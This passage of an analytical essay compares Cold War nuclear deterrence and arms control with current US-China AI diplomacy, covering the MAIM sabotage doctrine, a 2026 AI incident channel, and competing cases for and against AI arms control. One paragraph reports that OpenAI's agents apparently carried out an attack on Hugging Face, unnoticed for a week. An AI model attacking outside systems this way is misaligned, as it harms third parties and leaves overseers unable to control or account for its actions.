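Only the two most modest agreements survive. No framework has replaced New START, according to Gulf News' *'No winners in nuclear war'*. On 19 November 2026, Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin jointly declared that nobody can win a nuclear war and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, without setting a date or format. Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev made almost the same declaration in 1985, as Mint's *Trump, Xi and Putin revive Reagan-Gorbachev nuclear pledge* points out, and signed the INF Treaty two years later. But China still refuses to negotiate cuts because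 its arsenal is much smaller than those of the other two countries.

### Mutual assured destruction

In the ABM Treaty, two governments agreed to leave their own people largely undefended. The theory of mutual assured destruction explains why. Suppose two countries have 1,000 single-warhead missiles each, and one strikes first and destroys 90 per cent of the other's missiles. If the remaining 100 can reach the attacker's cities, the attacker would lose far more than it could gain, so neither country strikes first.

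Good missile defences can make both countries less safe. Suppose the attacker can shoot down 90 of the other country's 100 missiles. A reckless leader might accept being hit by the remaining ten. The other country would have to build many more missiles to restore its threat of retaliation, and in a crisis it might fire early for fear of losing them.

Deterrence of this kind depends on several conditions. Enough weapons must survive a surprise attack, which is why both superpowers put missiles in submarines. The victim must know who attacked. Leaders on both sides must care about their country's survival and have control of their own forces, and their warning systems must not report attacks that aren't happening. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported five American missiles in flight. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, guessed correctly that it was a false alarm, partly because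 he expected a real attack to involve far more missiles. The system had mistaken sunlight on clouds for launches.

The threat must also be believable. Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, recalls Henry Kissinger's 1957 objection that a threat to start all-out nuclear war was too suicidal to be credible. The United States later adopted a range of smaller options so that a president would not have to choose between surrender and catastrophe.

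### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that a comparable deterrent already exists for AI, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang is now Meta's chief AI officer. A state that built superintelligence first might dominate the others, or might lose control of it and endanger everyone. Rivals would find both outcomes intolerable, so they would sabotage the project before it succeeded. They could start with spying, then use cyberattacks to quietly spoil a model's training and, as a last resort, bomb the data centres. A government that expected this would not make an open bid for dominance. To keep the arrangement stable, the three recommend that governments make clear how they would escalate, build data centres far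 from cities and tell each other more about their projects.

A nuclear power retaliates after an attack that everyone can see. Under MAIM, a government would have to act on a forecast. Suppose it counts a rival's dominance as a loss of 100 points and a nuclear war as a loss of 1,000. It thinks sabotage would work half the time and would lead to nuclear war 1 per cent of the time. If *p* is the chance that the rival's current project would bring dominance, sabotage is worthwhile when:

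0.5 × 100 × *p* > 0.01 × 1,000, or *p* > 20 per cent

If American developers put *p* at 5 per cent while Chinese officials put it at 30 per cent (both figures are invented), the Americans would carry on without knowing that China was about to act.

Such misjudgements are likely because satellite images can show a data centre but not what a model inside it has learned. The threshold is also unclear, since companies train stronger models every few months and no particular one marks the start of a bid for dominance. Bombing a data centre in Texas would be an attack on a nuclear-armed country. Quiet sabotage is less dangerous, but it will not deter a developer who mistakes it for an ordinary bug, and a copy of the model's weights may survive elsewhere. Defenders of MAIM can reply that only a few companies lead the field, which makes them easier to spy on, and that even an uncertain threat may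 discourage a government.

States have sabotaged nuclear programmes. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, and around 2010 a computer worm widely attributed to the United States and Israel wrecked about 1,000 Iranian centrifuges. But neither target had nuclear weapons, and Iraq responded by secretly enlarging its programme. American officials discussed attacking China's nuclear sites before its first test in 1964 but decided against it. This record suggests that strong states sabotage weaker ones, but it offers little evidence that the United States or China would openly attack the other's data centres. Successful covert sabotage, however, might never become public.

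### The American-Chinese incident channel

The United States and China have started much as the superpowers did in 1963, with a line of communication. At a summit in Washington in September 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to create a channel for AI incidents and a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). Trump did not intend to slow down, and has declared that the United States opposes "anything to control or stifle" superintelligence, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

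Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that the two governments would use the channel to warn each other promptly about serious incidents. He also expected them to compare methods for testing advanced models before release, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026).

The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi said their countries should work together against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The next day Bessent announced that they had agreed AI should never start a major military operation without human involvement, as AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports.

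According to VOA, no written statement from the summit includes that promise. Neither government has explained how it would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). In November 2024, Xi and President Joe Biden agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments put that in writing. The new promise covers far more, but nobody has defined what counts as a "major" operation.

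The summit brought no big breakthrough, although China promised more cooperation on AI in its official account, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. None of these reports describes a working incident channel. Trump and Xi plan to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

The two sides also have to decide what the channel is for. An investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* asks whether an "incident" would include a stolen model, an AI-assisted break-in or a market crash, and who would staff each end. LaRoche, quoted in the same article, imagines AI agents getting into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure, and sees no clear way for one government to assure the other that it had not ordered an attack.

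A hotline for AI would be harder to use than the one set up in 1963. When Johnson used that hotline in 1967, he knew what his aircraft were doing. By its own account, OpenAI discovered only on 20 July, a week after the attack on Hugging Face ended, that its agents had probably carried it out. If the victim had been a Chinese power company, officials in Washington could not have explained the attack during that week, because OpenAI did not yet understand it. A hotline also requires the other side to answer, and China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after American forces shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023.

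Continued rivalry need not prevent an agreement. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened its limits on Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips, but the meeting still went ahead. In May 1972 Nixon ordered the mining of North Vietnam's main harbour, which Soviet ships used, and about two weeks later he signed the SALT agreements in Moscow.

### Ferguson's case for détente

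Ferguson, a historian at the Hoover Institution, wants much more than a hotline. He calls for détente, the managed rivalry of the 1970s, based on an AI arms control agreement between the United States and China. The two countries would also use their joint dominance of advanced AI to stop models as capable as Claude Mythos Preview from spreading. He argues that AI could become a weapon of mass destruction and that the American lead frightens China. He thinks fear of an American cyberattack might push Xi to take control of Taiwan and TSMC's chip factories.

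Ferguson compares the present to the American atomic monopoly of 1945 to 1949. He concedes that the Soviets would not discuss limits on their strategic forces until they had caught up, but says that China should negotiate now because it is behind and therefore vulnerable. That may be good advice for China, but his own example gives little reason to expect China to follow it, since Stalin built a bomb when he was behind. China also refuses to negotiate nuclear cuts today on the grounds that its arsenal is smaller, which further weakens Ferguson's case.

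The 1963 test ban is a useful precedent. The Soviet Union signed it while well behind the United States, and could do so because the treaty did not freeze anyone's arsenal. China might similarly accept a ban on AI launching nuclear weapons long before it would accept a limit on AI training that preserved the American lead.

Ferguson's plan to stop dangerous models from spreading also has some historical support. The superpowers cooperated on the Non-Proliferation Treaty in the 1960s while their arms race continued. But that treaty took years to negotiate, and Ferguson cites Anthropic's estimate that other developers would match Mythos within six to 18 months.

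### Dodge and Hochberg's case against

Dodge and Hochberg (2026) argue in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* that China would sign an agreement and cheat. They say American courts would make American companies comply, while the Communist Party would decide whether Chinese companies did. They add that China wants talks because it is behind and would gain if everyone else slowed down. They also consider compliance impossible to verify, because the same model can draft a legal brief and a phishing campaign. They would have the United States deny China chips, equipment and expertise, and develop AI as fast as possible.

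Dodge and Hochberg cite Germany's violations of the Treaty of Versailles after the First World War and the Soviet Union's poor record of compliance. By their own account, other governments knew that Germany was cheating but lacked the will to respond, so the case shows weak enforcement and is little evidence of whether inspectors can detect cheating. The Soviet record is more mixed than they suggest. The Soviet Union largely kept to the limits on launchers, which satellites could count, but it also ran a huge secret biological weapons programme that they could not measure. It built an illegal radar station at Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, which American satellites spotted in 1983, and Moscow admitted the violation six years later. The Soviets cheated most where they were least likely to be caught, which supports Dodge and Hochberg's doubts about limits on software or copied weights. It is weaker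 evidence against limits on the largest data centres, which outsiders can find.

Their own policy depends on some of the same checks. They say inspectors cannot police computing power, but they want strict controls on every chip, including those already in use. They also admit that today's export controls leak. One advantage of denial over a treaty is that the United States and its allies can attempt it without China's consent. They cite estimates that the West's hold on key technology will last five to ten years, and they expect it to last closer to ten only if enforcement is strict. Bessent said in November that China was ordering few of the advanced chips it may legally buy, because it is trying to build its own.

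Their objections also apply much less to an incident channel, which sets no limits and so leaves little to cheat on. A government can still use one to lie. On 18 October 1962, the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, told Kennedy in person that Soviet aid to Cuba was purely defensive, although Kennedy already had photographs of Soviet missile sites there.
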